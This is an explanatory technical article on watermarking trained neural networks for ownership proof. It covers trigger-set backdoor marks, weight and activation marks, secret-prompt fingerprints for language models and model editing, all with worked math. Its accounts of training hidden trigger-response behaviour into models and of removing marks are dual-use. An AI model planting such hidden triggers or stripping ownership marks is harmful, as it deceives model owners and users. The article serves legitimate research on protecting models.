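# Trigger-set and task-agnostic watermarks for trained models: verification, task dependence and resistance to removal

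## What is a model watermark, and how do the two families differ?

A model watermark is a secret mark that the owner of a trained neural network puts into it, so that the owner can later show that a suspect model came from that network. The mark does not prevent copying, but evidence of copying matters because training a good model is expensive and copying the finished file costs almost nothing. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) recounts two cases from 2024. In one, an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to the sharing site Hugging Face, and the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that it was an internal model that had leaked through a business partner's employee. In the other, the team behind Llama3-V withdrew it after admitting that they had built it on another group's model without credit.

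The source model is the owner's watermarked model. A derived model is any model made from it, by altering its weights or by training a new network on its outputs. Many papers call a derived model a "surrogate".

### Weights, layers and room for a mark

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. A layer's outputs for a given input are its activations. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and its last layer produces a probability for each class. Training gradually adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. Fine-tuning continues training from already trained weights, usually on a smaller set of new data.

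Most networks have far more weights than their task requires, so many settings of the weights do the job about equally well. This makes watermarking possible. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the idea, explained that the owner only has to guide training towards a good setting that also carries the mark.

### Embedding, extracting and verifying

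Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, define a watermark by three procedures. Embedding takes a model, a message and a watermark key, and returns a marked model. The key is whatever secret the owner needs to find the mark again: a set of pictures, say, or a matrix of random numbers. Extraction takes the key and a suspect model and returns a message. Verification then compares the extracted message $\hat{m}$ with the original $m$, bit by bit, and computes the share that agree:

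$$\text{watermark accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of positions where } \hat{m}_i = m_i}{\text{length of the message}}$$

If 250 of 256 bits match, the watermark accuracy is about 0.98. The verifier declares the suspect a derived model when the accuracy reaches a set threshold. This threshold must be well above 0.5 because an unrelated model will match about half the bits of a random message by chance.

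Multi-bit watermarks carry a message, such as the owner's signature or a serial number that identifies which customer's copy leaked. Zero-bit watermarks carry no message, so a check can only show whether the mark is present.

Most papers judge a scheme by roughly the same six requirements. The marked model must perform about as well as it would without the mark (fidelity). Uchida and colleagues' image classifier, for instance, got 7.97% of test pictures wrong with a 256-bit mark and 8.04% wrong without one. Models derived from the marked model must keep the mark (robustness), and models that others trained independently must not appear to carry it (integrity, or few false matches). The mark should have room for a long message (capacity), and embedding and checking it should take little computation compared with training (efficiency). Nobody without the key should be able to tell that the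 mark is there (secrecy).

Every watermarking scheme has to trade some requirements against others. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) describes a three-way trade-off between capacity, fidelity and robustness, in which a longer message reduces the other two. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) points out that a detector that flags every model will never miss a stolen one, but will also flag every honest developer's model.

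The list of requirements has grown. Uchida and colleagues' original version does not cover false matches, and Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepSigns*, added a requirement about them a year later. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, also required unforgeability, meaning that an outsider must not be able to produce a key that passes the check. *VertMark* (2026), a scheme for language models, keeps that requirement, but the first on its list is that the mark must stay detectable after the model is fine-tuned for a later task.

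A formal standard now covers part of this subject. The non-profit standards body MPAI published *Neural Network Traceability* (2025), which IEEE (2026) has adopted as standard 3309-2026. A tester marks several networks with several messages, damages them in prescribed ways, such as deleting up to 90% of the weights in each layer, smallest first, and then counts the misses and false alarms. Other tests measure how much computation the watermark requires and how it affects the model's performance. The standard does not cover forgery.

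### Text watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark on generated text or images marks a model's output, and the person checking it examines a piece of content. The usual method for text biases the choice of each next word towards a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary, which leaves a statistical trace. This gives the owner of a published model little protection because, as Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAME*, whoever holds the weights also controls how the model picks its words and can leave the bias out. The classification depends on purpose as much as on technique. Some methods train the text signal into the weights themselves, but Xu and colleagues still class them as text watermarks because they aim to trace content.

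Strictly speaking, a fingerprint is an identifying trait that a model already has. On this basis, MPAI defines watermarking as an active method that alters a network and fingerprinting as a passive one that leaves the weights unchanged. The two are also checked differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, describe a watermark detector as working from a key, whereas a fingerprint matcher compares the suspect model with a reference model and judges how similar they are.

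Language-model researchers often ignore the distinction between watermarks and fingerprints. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of embedded trigger called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another, and Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for both. The distinction is still worth keeping because an owner can look for a fingerprint in a model that has already been released, but must embed a watermark before release.

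### The two families

The owner of a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, for example, can watermark it by picking 100 pictures, assigning each a wrong label, and training the model to give those labels for those pictures and correct labels for everything else. The pictures and their chosen labels form a trigger set. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the pictures and counts how many of the chosen labels it returns. A model trained independently is unlikely to make the same 100 mistakes. Adi and colleagues proposed this design, borrowing it from security research, where such planted behaviour is called a backdoor and normally counts as an attack.

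The other family needs no trigger pictures at all. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme the key is a secret matrix $X$ of random numbers, and the owner reads bit $j$ of the message directly from the weights $w$ of one layer:

$$b_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i X_{ji}\, w_i \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } b_j = 0$$

With three weights of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 and a key row of 1, 0.5 and −2, the sum is 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the bit is 1. The real version used 576 numbers, each averaged over the layer's filters, and a key with 256 rows. This is a parameter watermark. An architecture watermark belongs to the same family but puts the message into the network's structure. For example, in *Structural Watermarking to Deep Neural Networks via Network Channel Pruning*, Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2021) let the message decide what fraction of the channels (parallel feature detectors) to cut from each chosen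 layer.

### Carrier, access and task

Where a watermark sits, what its verifier needs and whether it depends on the model's task are separate properties. Trigger sets might be expected to allow anyone to check them from outside but to belong to one task, and parameter marks to require the weights but suit any task. *SEW* (2026) links the type of mark to access in this way. It divides watermarks by the access they require, then places secret input-output pairs in one group and marks in parameters, structures or activations in the other. This works as a rough guide, but each of the expected pairings has exceptions.

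A watermark can be embedded in a model's weights, its architecture, the activations that particular inputs produce, or its final outputs. Li and colleagues call a watermark static if the verifier reads it from the weights alone, and dynamic if it appears only when the network processes chosen inputs.

Separately, watermarks differ in the access that verification requires. A black-box verifier can only send inputs and see outputs, while a white-box verifier can read the model's weights or activations. Li and colleagues observe that white-box schemes can be static or dynamic. *DeepSigns*, the standard dynamic example, stores its bits in average activations, so the verifier has to feed the model secret inputs and read the activations they produce. *DICTION* (2022) describes the *DeepSigns* key as a trigger set, so white-box schemes can use trigger sets too.

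Other schemes require more access than ordinary queries but do not require reading the weights. Song and colleagues give every token (word or word fragment) in a language model's vocabulary a secret second code. The verifier feeds these codes directly into the model, past the point where ordinary text enters, which a normal chat interface does not allow. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels*, mark the model's architecture and recover the mark from the timing of memory accesses while the suspect model runs. This requires a program on the same processor.

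Task dependence is harder to define because "task-agnostic" has two senses, neither of which implies the other. It may mean that the owner can embed the mark without data from the task the model will serve, or that the owner can still read the mark after someone has retrained the model for a different task.

Uchida and colleagues embed their mark during ordinary training on the task's own images, so their main method fails in the first sense. It did well in the second. They marked a network while training it on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, then retrained it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and all 256 bits came back correctly. Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues (2022), in *TATTOOED*, satisfy the first sense by construction, since they add the mark straight to the weights:

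$$W_{\text{marked}} = W + \gamma\, C b$$

Here $b$ is the message written as +1s and −1s, $C$ is a matrix of secret random codes, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the mark. The formula contains no training examples, but only an experiment can show whether such a mark survives a change of task.

Masrani, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Agnostic Language Model Watermarking via High Entropy Passthrough Layers*, aim for a watermark that is task-agnostic in both senses, using only black-box access. They add layers that make a language model produce near-random text whenever the prompt contains a secret key, and they train those layers on general text, with no data from later tasks.

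The table places one scheme in each combination that these works occupy.

| Scheme | Where the mark sits | What the verifier needs | Data for embedding | What ties the reading to the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | Outputs | Black-box access and the trigger set | The task's own data | The answers are the task's own labels |
| Masrani and colleagues | Outputs | Black-box access and prompts with a secret key | General text, none from later tasks | Nothing |
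| Song and colleagues | Outputs | Access to the point where token codes enter, and the secret codes | General instructions, none from later tasks | Nothing |
| Rouhani and colleagues (white-box version) | Activations | White-box access and chosen inputs | The task's own data | The averages belong to the task's classes |
| Uchida and colleagues | Weights | White-box access, no inputs | The task's own data | Nothing |
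| Pagnotta and colleagues | Weights | White-box access, no inputs | None | Nothing |
| Zhao and colleagues | Architecture | The suspect's structure and the unmarked original | The task's own data, to restore accuracy after cutting | Nothing |
| Lou and colleagues | Architecture | Hardware timings while the model runs | A stand-in dataset for the design search | Nothing |

No method combines black-box access with reading a mark directly from the weights, because a black-box verifier never sees the weights. Trigger sets, however, do not always require task data. Song and colleagues criticize existing triggers for needing it, which is true of the rival methods in their comparison. For the test on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, they marked every rival with SST-2 data. The criticism does not apply to passthrough layers, which Masrani and colleagues had published almost two years earlier.

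## How does a trigger-set watermark work?

In every trigger-set watermark scheme, the owner tests whether a suspect model gives the owner's chosen answers to secret inputs. Schemes differ mainly in how the owner picks the inputs and embeds the answers in the model.

### A ten-class example from start to finish

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, including cars, cats, frogs and ships. Adi and colleagues watermarked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 abstract images that show none of these things. They assigned each image one of the ten classes at random, so one abstract pattern was labelled "automobile". Because the labels are random, someone who learns a few of them cannot work out the rest.

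Adi and colleagues trained on the photographs in batches of 100 and added two trigger images to every batch. One pass through the photographs took 500 batches, so each of the 100 triggers appeared about ten times per pass. Over the full run of 60 passes, each trigger appeared about 600 times, while each photograph appeared only 60 times.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the 100 trigger images and records the class it returns for each. Suppose the first five triggers should give automobile, frog, ship, cat and frog, and the model returns automobile, frog, ship, dog and frog. Four of the five match. If 93 of the 100 match, the watermark accuracy is 93/100 = 0.93.

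An unrelated ten-class model should match the chosen labels on about one in ten triggers by chance. Adi and colleagues' unmarked model matched 7 of the 100 triggers, and their marked model matched all of them. A suspect model with 93 matches looks like a copy that has lost a few of the trigger labels, although the exact threshold for calling it a copy depends on the odds of a chance match.

### The joint training loss

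Training works by lowering a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. For a trigger-set watermark, the loss has one part for the ordinary data $D$ and another for the trigger set $T$:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(t,a)\in T} \ell\big(f_\theta(t), a\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for the class probabilities it assigns to an input $x$, $y$ for the true label of an ordinary input and $a$ for the chosen answer to a trigger $t$. The function $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the desired label. A probability of 0.1 gives a value of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.99 gives about 0.01. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the triggers count.

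Adi and colleagues add two triggers to every 100 photographs, which has the same effect as setting $\lambda$ to 0.02 directly. This small value is enough because a trigger that the model still gets wrong has a large loss, so it keeps changing the model's weights long after most photographs have stopped doing so.

They also tried four and eight triggers per batch, but two worked best. They suspect the cause is batch normalization, which rescales activations using the average and spread of the current batch during training and long-run averages afterward. Adding more of the abstract trigger images to a batch puts more emphasis on the triggers and slows learning of the main task.

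A watermarked model has to meet two conditions, which *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) states as inequalities. The model may fail to give the assigned label on at most a tiny share of the triggers, and it may disagree with the unmarked model on at most a small share of ordinary test inputs. The second condition is stricter than equal accuracy, since two models can both score 93% and still make different mistakes. Most papers, including Adi and colleagues', report only the accuracies.

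### Why a network can memorise the pairs

Trigger labels take up very little of a model's capacity. A random choice among ten classes carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so 100 labels carry about 332 bits, whereas the model Adi and colleagues used, a standard 18-layer image network called ResNet-18, has roughly 11 million weights. The abstract images also look nothing like the photographs, so training can change the model's outputs for them without much effect on its outputs for photographs.

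Adi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Model | Correct on ordinary test images | Triggers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No watermark | 93.42% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked from the start | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked after training | 93.65% | 100% |
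| CIFAR-100 | No watermark | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked from the start | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked after training | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet | No watermark | 66.64% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Marked from the start | 66.51% | 100% |

The accuracy changes are all below half a percentage point and go in both directions, so they may just be normal variation between training runs. However, Adi and colleagues warn that accuracy drops if the trigger set grows too large.

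Tests on standard images may also miss the damage. Zhu, Liang and colleagues argue in *Reliable Model Watermarking* that memorised triggers make a model more vulnerable to evasion attacks, in which someone adds a small distortion to an ordinary input so that the model misclassifies it. Learning a wrong answer creates a shortcut from some feature of the trigger to that answer. An attacker who has never seen the trigger set can still search for a distortion that activates the shortcut.

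Zhu and colleagues say that random wrong labels also cause this problem, not only triggers that share a visible pattern. To test this, they take images that the model has learned with wrong labels and look for a single distortion that restores the correct classes when subtracted from all of them. They then add that distortion to new images to make the model misclassify them. An owner who checks only ordinary accuracy could therefore miss a real weakness, particularly if the model will be used where people try to make it misclassify inputs.

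### Marking from the start or afterwards

The owner can include the triggers in training from the start, or continue training a finished model with the triggers added. Including them from the start adds only two images per 100, but the owner has to plan for it. Adding them afterwards suits someone who already has a trained model and does not want to repeat the whole run.

Adi and colleagues got a perfect trigger score straight after embedding, whether they marked the model from the start of training or later, and the ordinary accuracies differed by less than 0.2 points. Further training damaged the later marks more, so they marked models from the start in the rest of their experiments.

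### Committing to the key

A list of odd images and matching answers is weak evidence of ownership if the claimant could have made it after the fact. Anyone can send 100 random pictures to somebody else's model, record the answers and present the result as a trigger set. Adi and colleagues guard against this with a commitment, a cryptographic tool that keeps data hidden until the owner reveals it and prevents the owner from changing it after committing to it.

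A simple commitment uses a hash function $H$, which turns any data into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. To commit to a trigger image $t$, the owner draws a random string $r$, joins the two and publishes

$$c = H(t \,\|\, r)$$

The random string matters most for the labels. If there are only ten classes, an outsider could hash all ten names and see which hash matches the commitment, but adding a long random string makes this infeasible. The owner makes one commitment for each image and one for each label, so 100 triggers need 200 commitments. The owner then publishes the commitments somewhere that records the date, such as a blockchain, and keeps the images, labels and random strings secret.

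In a dispute, the owner hands the secrets to the verifier, who does three things:

1. The verifier checks that none of the chosen labels is correct for its image. Otherwise a claimant could commit to 100 photographs of cats labelled "cat", which any good classifier would match.
2. The verifier recomputes the commitments and compares them with the published ones.
3. The verifier sends the images to the suspect model and accepts the claim if all but a small, agreed share of the answers match.

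Adi and colleagues prove that this is secure, but only by assuming that the backdoor is hard to remove for someone who does not know the triggers. Experiments are needed to test whether real networks satisfy that assumption. Verification also reveals the triggers, and a dishonest verifier could pass them to the accused, who could then train the model to stop responding to them. The basic scheme therefore needs a judge or another trusted third party.

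### Patterns, noise and unrelated images

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed three kinds of trigger. The first is an ordinary image with a meaningful pattern added, such as a word stamped across a photograph of a car. The second is an ordinary image with noise added. The third is an image unrelated to the task, such as a handwritten digit for a model that sorts animals and vehicles. Adi and colleagues' abstract images belong to this third kind.

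For a stamped pattern, Zhu and colleagues write the trigger as

$$x_{\text{trigger}} = x \odot (1 - m) + \delta \odot m$$

where $x$ is an ordinary image, $\delta$ is the pattern and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $m$ is 1 where the pattern should cover the picture and 0 where the picture should stay as it was. Values in between blend the two. If the owner adds the same noise to every picture, noise triggers fit the formula as well, with a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

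If the triggers are 100 unrelated images with random labels, the model has to memorise the label of each one. If they share a pattern, the model learns a single rule, for instance that any picture with a certain patch belongs to class 0. The owner can then make new triggers for every check by adding the patch to pictures the model has never seen.

Huang and colleagues trained a model to follow such a rule by putting a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in the bottom right corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, about 500 pictures, and labelling all of them as class 0. The model's ordinary accuracy was 79.47%, against about 79% without the mark. When they stamped the patch on test images, the model returned class 0 for 90.39% of them. Adi and colleagues reported 100%, but they tested their model on the exact pictures it had trained on, while Huang and colleagues tested whether the rule carried over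 to new ones.

Anyone who discovers a shared patch has the whole key. Researchers have also spent years building tools to detect such patterns, because attackers plant them too. Zhu and colleagues say this prompted a move towards triggers without a fixed pattern. Unrelated images have no shared pattern, but they are easy to spot, so the operator of a suspect model could filter them out as they arrive. Noise is harder for a person to notice, but it may also be harder for the model to detect. None of the three is clearly best, and the choice depends on what the owner expects the operator to look for.

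### Triggers near the decision boundary

All the triggers described so far come from outside the model. *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017) computes triggers from the model to be marked. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one class to another. An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly to push it over that boundary, such as a picture that still looks like a cat but that the model classifies as a dog.

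A standard way to make one is to work out which small change to each pixel would raise the loss, and take a step in that direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. Some of the changed pictures cross the boundary and are misclassified, while others end up on the correct side but close to the boundary. The owner fine-tunes the model on both kinds, with their true labels, until it classifies every one correctly. This moves the boundary slightly around each picture, which is the "stitching" of the title. The changed pictures and their true labels form the trigger set.

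The test is then the reverse of Adi and colleagues'. The owner looks for a model that correctly classifies difficult pictures, many of which other models should get wrong. The mark is zero-bit, though Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan suggest that the classes or scores the remote model returns could carry more information.

Since the chosen labels are correct, the owner does not have to teach the model anything false. But the watermark then depends on other models mislabeling the same pictures, because an independent model that labels them correctly will look like a copy. Adi and colleagues objected that nobody knew when an adversarial example made for one model would also fool another. Boundary triggers would also fail the first step of their verification, which rejects any trigger whose label is correct.

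Zhu and colleagues later returned to true answers to avoid the shortcut problem. They use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create entirely new pictures that belong to a known class but that classifiers tend to get wrong, then train the owner's model to recognise them. They report that the marked model resists evasion attacks better than models with conventional trigger sets. As before, a strong independent model might also recognise the pictures, and this may become more likely as classifiers improve.

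### Secret prompts for language models

For a language model, the triggers are prompts and the chosen answers are text, because the model has no fixed list of classes. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) uses ten prompts, each containing a random jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and other tokens from the model's vocabulary. In the simplest version, the word "FINGERPRINT" follows the jumble. The chosen answer to all ten prompts is the Japanese word for hedgehog.

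Each secret pair comes with five ordinary instructions and answers, which keep the model from producing nonsense, so ten pairs make only 60 training examples. Training LLaMA2 13B, which has 13 billion weights, on these examples took less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor. An earlier method needed about 14,000 examples from the later task and an estimated 280 minutes. A single pair, with six training examples in total, also worked on the 7-billion-weight version.

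It was harder to avoid damaging the model. When the researchers updated all the weights with the simplest prompts, the model learned the pairs but did much worse on standard tests. They then tried changing only the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers before the first layer. This did even more damage, and the model learned fewer of the pairs.

They found two ways to fix it. The first keeps the check black-box. They wrapped the jumble in a natural request to decrypt a message, and they changed what the loss counts. The usual language-model loss for a prompt $x$ and reply $y$ has two parts:

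$$-\log p(x, y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first part trains the model to predict the random jumble itself, which is noise. Dropping it leaves only the part that ties the reply to the prompt. With both changes, average performance over 24 tasks rose slightly, possibly because the ordinary instructions in the training set made the model better at following instructions.

The second fix uses an adapter, a small extra set of weights that the owner keeps secret. If $e$ is a token's row in the embedding table, the adapter replaces it with $e + eAB$, where $A$ and $B$ are two narrow matrices. The owner trains the table and the adapter together, then releases the model with the new table but without the adapter. The effects on the 24 tasks were negligible. To check a suspect model, the owner combines its embedding table with the adapter and the original model's remaining weights. This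 version therefore has a trigger set and still needs white-box access.

An ordinary user is very unlikely to trigger the reply by accident. The researchers generated 2,000 free sentences from each of four models marked by the black-box method, and only one of the 8,000 contained the hedgehog word. Ordinary instructions never triggered the reply. Similar prompts with different jumbled text almost never triggered it in ten of twelve fine-tuned copies, but they did so 19.6% and 35.7% of the time in the other two. Someone who knows the general format would have a real chance of exposing the mark in those two copies.

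### Editing the answer into the weights

A jumble of characters answered with "hedgehog" looks odd to anyone reading the logs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EditMark*, use questions that have many correct answers and hide the message in which answer the model gives. One such question asks for five random integers that satisfy $(x-10)(x-100) < 0$. The 89 integers from 11 to 99 all qualify, and the order of the five counts as well, so the number of possible answers is

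$$\frac{89!}{84!} = 89 \times 88 \times 87 \times 86 \times 85 \approx 4.98 \text{ billion}$$

That is slightly more than $2^{32}$, so one question can carry a 32-bit message.

As a smaller example, suppose the model has to name two of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 12 ordered answers, enough for 3 bits. Each first number leaves three choices for the second, so to encode the message 101, which is 5 in decimal, the owner divides 5 by 3 and gets 1 with remainder 2. These are the positions of the two numbers, counting from zero. Position 1 in the list is the number 2, and position 2 among the remaining numbers 1, 3 and 4 is the number 4. The model must answer "2, 4", and the owner recovers the message as $1 \times 3 + 2 = 5$.

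EditMark gets the answer into the model without ordinary training. It changes one weight matrix $W$ in one middle layer and treats it as a lookup table. The activations that a question produces go in, and activations that lead to a particular answer come out. The method first searches for output activations that would make the model give the wanted answer, then calculates a change $\Delta$ to the matrix:

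$$\min_{\Delta}\; \big\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\big\|^2 + \big\|\Delta P\big\|^2 \qquad \text{with } \Delta P K_0 = 0$$

$K_1$ holds the inputs for the watermark questions, and $V_1$ holds the outputs they should produce. $K_0$ holds inputs for knowledge that the model should keep, and the matrix $P$ removes any part of the weight change that would affect that knowledge. The method calculates the change directly with matrix algebra and repeats this step for up to three rounds. Part of each edit uses inputs with random noise added, so that the watermark does not depend on the weights staying exactly the same.

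Li, Chen and colleagues marked five language models, the largest with about 8 billion weights. A 32-bit message took 9 to 13 seconds, and a 128-bit message, which needs four questions, took up to 62 seconds. The researchers recovered every message from the marked models when these had not been altered after marking. The average score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 44.1% before marking and 44.4% after, and scores on three other benchmarks changed just as little.

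The EditMark paper reports a speed-up of more than 300 times over fine-tuning, which it says takes 6,875 seconds on average. That figure is essentially the average for one rival, KIMark, which trains the model on a set of watermarked facts. Fine-tuning can be much faster, as the one-minute run on LLaMA2 13B shows. EditMark has a clearer advantage in capacity, since the ten hedgehog prompts all share one reply and carry no message.

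The disguise is imperfect. Edits for similar questions interfere with one another, so the researchers had GPT-4o write question templates of different forms. One of the four published examples, an inequality with logarithms, has no integer solutions. Any list of numbers the model gave in reply would be wrong, and a careful reader of the logs could notice.

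## How is a watermark written into a model's parameters?

To mark a model's parameters, the owner needs a rule that turns thousands of weights into a short string of bits. The owner also needs a way to change the weights until the rule gives the chosen string, without making the model worse at its task.

### Reading bits from averaged filters

Uchida and colleagues marked one convolutional layer of an image classifier. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input to detect patterns. This one had 64 filters with 576 weights each (3 × 3 positions for each of 64 input channels). The owner averages the filters position by position to get a list of 576 numbers, $w$. Anyone can reorder the filters and adjust the next layer to match, but this doesn't change the average. Each row of the secret matrix $X$ gives one weighted sum of the numbers in $w$, and the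 sign of that sum is one bit.

To embed a message, the owner has to train the network so that each sum comes out with the right sign. A sign jumps from one value to the other and gives training nothing gradual to work on, so Uchida and colleagues replace it with a smooth version that lies between 0 and 1:

$$y_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_j}}, \qquad s_j = \sum_i X_{ji}\, w_i$$

A sum of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive sum gives almost 1. The embedding loss is small when every $y_j$ is close to its message bit $b_j$:

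$$E_R(w) = -\sum_j \big[\, b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\,\big]$$

The owner adds this term, $E_R$, to the ordinary loss $E_0$ and trains on $E_0 + \lambda E_R$, with $\lambda$ set to 0.01. $E_R$ has the same formula as the loss of an ordinary yes-or-no classifier, but training adjusts the weights that a fixed secret matrix multiplies, rather than adjusting the multipliers applied to fixed data.

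Differentiating the embedding loss shows what it does to each weight. It moves $w_i$ in proportion to

$$\sum_j (b_j - y_j)\, X_{ji}$$

Training adds a row of the key to the weights if that row's bit should be 1, and subtracts it if the bit should be 0. The size of the change depends on how wrong the bit still is, so a bit that is already clearly correct has almost no further effect.

### An example with four weights and two bits

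Suppose the averaged weights are 0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, and the owner wants to embed the message 1, 0. The key has the rows (1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, 1). Real keys contain random decimals, but this one uses only 1 and −1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

The first sum is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.4, and the second is 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.2. Both are negative, so the weights currently encode the bits 0, 0, and the first bit is wrong. The smooth values are 0.40 and 0.45, so the errors are 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 and 0 − 0.45 = −0.45.

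Training therefore adds 0.60 times the first row and subtracts 0.45 times the second, which gives the direction (0.15, −1.05, 1.05, 0.15). With a step size of 0.2, the four weights change by 0.03, −0.21, 0.21 and 0.03.

| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.10, −0.20, −0.30, −0.40 | 0.13, −0.41, −0.09, −0.37 |
| First sum | −0.40, read as 0 | 0.08, read as 1 |
| Second sum | −0.20, read as 0 | −0.56, read as 0 |
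| Embedding loss | 1.51 | 1.11 |

The step corrected the first bit and made the second more secure. The two changes did not interfere because the rows are at right angles, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Long random rows are also nearly at right angles to each other, which is why, according to Li and colleagues, all the bits can share the same weights.

The example leaves out the ordinary loss, which also changes these weights at every step. The real run made 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 64, or about 156,000 steps, which was plenty of time to find weights that satisfied both the ordinary loss and the watermark.

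### What the key looks like and how much it can hold

Uchida and colleagues compared three kinds of key. A direct key ties each bit of the watermark to one averaged weight, a difference key ties it to the difference between two averaged weights, and a random key spreads it over all 576 averaged weights. Test error rose from 8.04% to 8.21% with the direct key and to 8.37% with the difference key, but did not rise with the random key.

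The direct key also made many weights unusually large, with a cluster near 2, which anyone who plotted the layer's weights would notice. The random key barely changed the distribution, but it does not stop an outsider from finding a matrix that extracts a different message from the same weights. Later designs therefore add protections such as secret "passport" inputs or the hashed keys of *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025).

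The number of averaged weights limits the message length. Each bit places one condition on the list $w$, and if there are more conditions than numbers in the list, it may be impossible to meet them all. A 2,048-bit message raised test error to 8.93% in a layer with 1,152 averaged weights. In a layer with 2,304, the same message did not raise the error, which was 7.75%.

An owner can also add the mark to a trained network by training it further. Uchida and colleagues got 7.70% test error this way, compared with 7.66% after the same extra training without a mark. They also embedded a mark using the network's own predictions in place of labels, so a model-sharing platform could mark a model for an owner who does not hand over the labels.

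Embedding a watermark by directly editing a trained network's weights worked badly. Uchida and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would encode the message, ignoring the network's original task. A small edit left 32% of the message bits wrong, and an edit large enough to get every bit right raised test error from 8.04% to 10.57%.

### Bits in average activations

*DeepSigns* stores its message in activations instead. Rouhani and colleagues argue that weights are a restrictive place for a watermark because they are the same for every input, while activations depend on both the weights and the data.

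The owner of a ten-class classifier chooses one or more classes to carry the message. For each chosen class, the owner averages one layer's activations over pictures of that class and multiplies the average $\mu$ by a secret random matrix $A$. The signs of the results are the bits, as in Uchida and colleagues' scheme, and a similar embedding loss pushes them towards the message. Another loss term pulls the activations for each class towards their own average and away from the averages of other classes. Activations for individual pictures then vary less around the class average, so it stores the bits more reliably.

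To read the mark, the owner feeds the suspect model ordinary training pictures from the marked classes, about 1% of the training data. The owner then averages the activations at the marked layer, multiplies the average by $A$ and compares the resulting bits with the original message. Unlike the triggers in a black-box trigger set, these pictures get their normal labels from the model, and the message is only in the activations.

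Rouhani and colleagues tested messages of 4 to 128 bits. A 4-bit message lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.54% to 98.13%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 78.47% to 80.7% for a small network with a 4-bit message, and from 91.42% to 92.02% for a larger network with a 128-bit message. They suggest that the extra loss terms reduce overfitting, which is plausible for the small network. If so, the gain comes from the added training constraints, and an owner could get it without a watermark. Training with a watermark took the same number of passes through the data as training without one.

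*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents PPMoE, a scheme that also uses both secret inputs and access to the model's internals. It marks language models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. A secret trigger at the start of a prompt changes which experts the model selects, and the owner reads the message from that selection.

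PPMoE gives every customer a different mark without training a new model for each. The owner first trains a small weight change for each possible symbol at each position of a code. With eight positions and six symbols, 48 weight changes can form about 1.7 million codes. The owner then adds the eight changes that match a customer's code to that customer's copy. Liu, Shin and Wang report tracing copies with up to 100% accuracy when they have access to the model's internals, and at least 98.8% from output probabilities alone.

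### Spreading the mark thinly over many weights

Using training to write a few hundred bits into a model is slow, particularly for language models. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the computation needed for retraining among the main faults of earlier weight watermarks. A spread watermark avoids retraining by making tiny changes to a very large number of weights.

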